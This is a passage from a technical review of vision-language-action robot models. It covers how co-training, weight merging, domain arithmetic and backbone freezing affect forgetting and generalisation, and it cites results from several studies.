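The robot results suggest an answer in between. Representing actions as rare tokens adds an artificial relabelling to the real skill, like flipping the labels of CIFAR-10. The model can learn this relabelling for familiar tasks, but it learns less well how to connect the new symbols to things that never appear in the robot data, such as a cartoon character. Representing actions as text keeps that connection but doesn't teach the motor skill. The text version had only an easy skill to learn, since it controlled the gripper's position but not its rotation.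 It also needed a median of 6.1 seconds for each round of actions, and a separate Gemini model judged whether each subtask was complete.

### Training on other data at the same time

Another advantage of writing actions as text is that robot data and ordinary image questions can share one output format. In *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA on a robot dataset and tested it on four simulated tasks, where its average success rate was 35.0%. Writing the actions as strings of digits raised this to 50.3%, mixing in image questions while keeping the original action tokens raised it to 51.1%, and doing both raised it to 78.2%. However, digit strings alone lowered success at opening a drawer from 16.7% to 1%.

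The largest comparison of such mixtures is *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, by Lin, Arora and colleagues. They trained 89 VLAs on about 4,000 hours of robot and human recordings and 50 million image-text examples, and tested them in over 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 real ones. Their baseline learned only from the target robot's continuous actions.

Adding image-text data made the robots better at new tasks, at following instructions, and at coping with changed lighting, textures and camera settings, but made no significant difference on familiar tasks in familiar conditions. Adding recordings from other robots had the same effect. Training on robot data alone degraded the backbone's representations of images and language, while the mixtures that improved performance preserved them.

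The effect of mixing in other data also depends on when they are added. Recordings from other robots helped most in an initial phase, before training on the target robot. Image-text data continued to help with new tasks when they were included in both phases. Lin, Arora and colleagues suggest that these data contain knowledge the robot data lack, so the model forgets that knowledge once it stops training on image-text examples.

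Discrete action tokens gave no significant benefit in their study, which seems to contradict Driess and colleagues. The likely explanation is that the baseline's backbone already learned from the action loss. A backbone insulated from that loss learns robot control only from the tokens, but one that receives it can do without them, as it did in the driving experiment.

Mixing other data into training does not guarantee that a model keeps its earlier abilities. π0.5, a successor of π0 trained on such a mixture, scored only 4.6 on documents and 5.1 on charts in the tests of Hancock, Wu and colleagues. InternVLA-M1 also had continued language training, yet in the cube test it scored 52% on celebrities, while Magma scored 94%.

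### Changing the weights after training

Developers who already have a VLA can try to restore the lost abilities without training it again. Weight averaging raised CLIP's accuracy on both old and new images, but it fails badly on robots. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) averaged PaliGemma with the token-writing version of π0. At equal weights, success on three sets of simulated tasks fell from 70–88% to 0%. With 90% of the weight on the VLA, success was only 5–17%, and the model answered no more image questions than before. As with the medical calculations, the original model had little of the new skill, and PaliGemma can't move a robot at all.

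Their method gives each part of the change its own coefficient. For every weight matrix they take the difference between the VLA and the original model and split it by singular value decomposition into simple directions:

W = W_VLM + Σ_k α_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

Each term σ_k u_k v_kᵀ is one direction of change, of size σ_k. Setting α_k = 1 keeps the term, and α_k = 0 removes it. The coefficients α_k are learned from robot recordings and image captions, with penalties for departing from either source model, while both sets of original weights stay frozen.

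| Model | Image questions (VQAv2) | Robot: spatial tasks | Robot: goal tasks | Robot: object tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 8.2 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 96.0 |
| One coefficient per layer | 38.2 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| One coefficient per direction | 48.7 | 89.3 | 88.1 | 93.3 |

The model in the last row recovers most of its image understanding and loses almost no robot performance. The changes that destroyed the language ability were therefore largely separable from those that control the arm, even within a single layer. The token-writing π0 recovered less, reaching 28.9% on image questions and losing about 9 points on the robot tasks. Its language and its actions share one output, which may make them harder to separate.

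Aissi and colleagues learned the coefficients from the same family of simulated tasks that they used for the robot scores, so those scores are in-distribution results. They also measured language and action separately. A merged model that describes a scene correctly may still fail to use that knowledge when it chooses what to pick up.

Weight arithmetic can also adapt a VLA to a new environment. *Domain Arithmetic* (2026) uses it to adapt to a moved camera or a similar but different robot arm from one demonstration of one task. An update learned from that demonstration mixes information about the task and the new environment. The method compares the singular components of weight changes, filters out the noisy ones, and adds only the part specific to the environment to a VLA that knows many tasks. With one demonstration, it outperformed earlier adaptation methods in simulation and on real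 robots.

Moving the camera is a pure domain shift only if the input x includes the camera's position. Otherwise, the same image may now require a different movement, and the model has to relearn part of the mapping from images to movements, even though it has already learned how to do the task.

### When freezing helps and when it blocks learning

A direct test of freezing is whether an action module can work with the original features. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, tried this with Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, on three sets of simulated tasks. They used either a small network (MLP) or a larger diffusion expert, similar to the one in π0. The success rates were:

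| Backbone | Action module | LIBERO-10 | SimplerBridge | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, frozen | Small MLP | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Pre-trained, frozen | Diffusion expert | 43.8 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Random start, trained | Diffusion expert | 68.6 | 28.9 | 30.1 |
| Pre-trained, then trained | Diffusion expert | 91.8 | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The small network extracted almost nothing useful from the frozen features. The larger one extracted more, but for this skill it still did worse than a model whose backbone was trained from random weights. The last row shows that the features were still valuable as a starting point for training.

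In the same study, preserving features helped in an earlier stage. Before any training on actions, the researchers trained the backbone to locate objects named in a question, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning scored higher on this task (6.8 out of 10, against 5.6 for LoRA), but it lowered general image understanding by 18 points. After later training on actions, average robot success was 73.2% with LoRA, 68.8% with full fine-tuning and 71.4% with no preparation. Locating objects is close to what the model could already do, so there was little to gain from changing all its weights. With a weaker starting model, PaliGemma2, even LoRA preparation lowered success on most tasks.

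Freezing part of a model can also work if another part alongside it can still learn. OpenVLA uses features from two visual encoders, and Grover and colleagues froze one and trained the other. In a model that already used digit strings and mixed data, this raised success only from 78.2% to 78.5% in familiar scenes, but from 73.1% to 76.6% in scenes with new backgrounds, lighting and camera angles. When they reworded the instruction to pick up a can, success fell from 90% to 85% with one encoder frozen and from 78% to 63% with neither frozen.

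By contrast, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues froze the whole visual part of OpenVLA while training the rest on 1,400 demonstrations, and success fell to 5% or less on every test. This is surprising because the visual part had already been trained on robot data, and the training setup may have contributed to the result. A penalty that kept the middle layers' features similar to those of a separate, frozen vision model worked better. It raised success with unfamiliar objects from 49% to 61% but didn't restore the lost knowledge of signs and weather symbols.

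Freezing is therefore reasonable for the parts of a robot controller that identify the goal, such as a spoon in a new kitchen, as long as another part can learn the movements. It blocks learning when the controller can use the image only through the frozen features. Before working on robustness, developers can check for this by training an action module on the frozen backbone and testing it on familiar tasks. If it fails, as it did in the experiments with Qwen3-VL, the backbone has to be trained on the actions too, through either the expert's gradients or action tokens. Training on images and language at the same time can then preserve much of what the backbone learned earlier.
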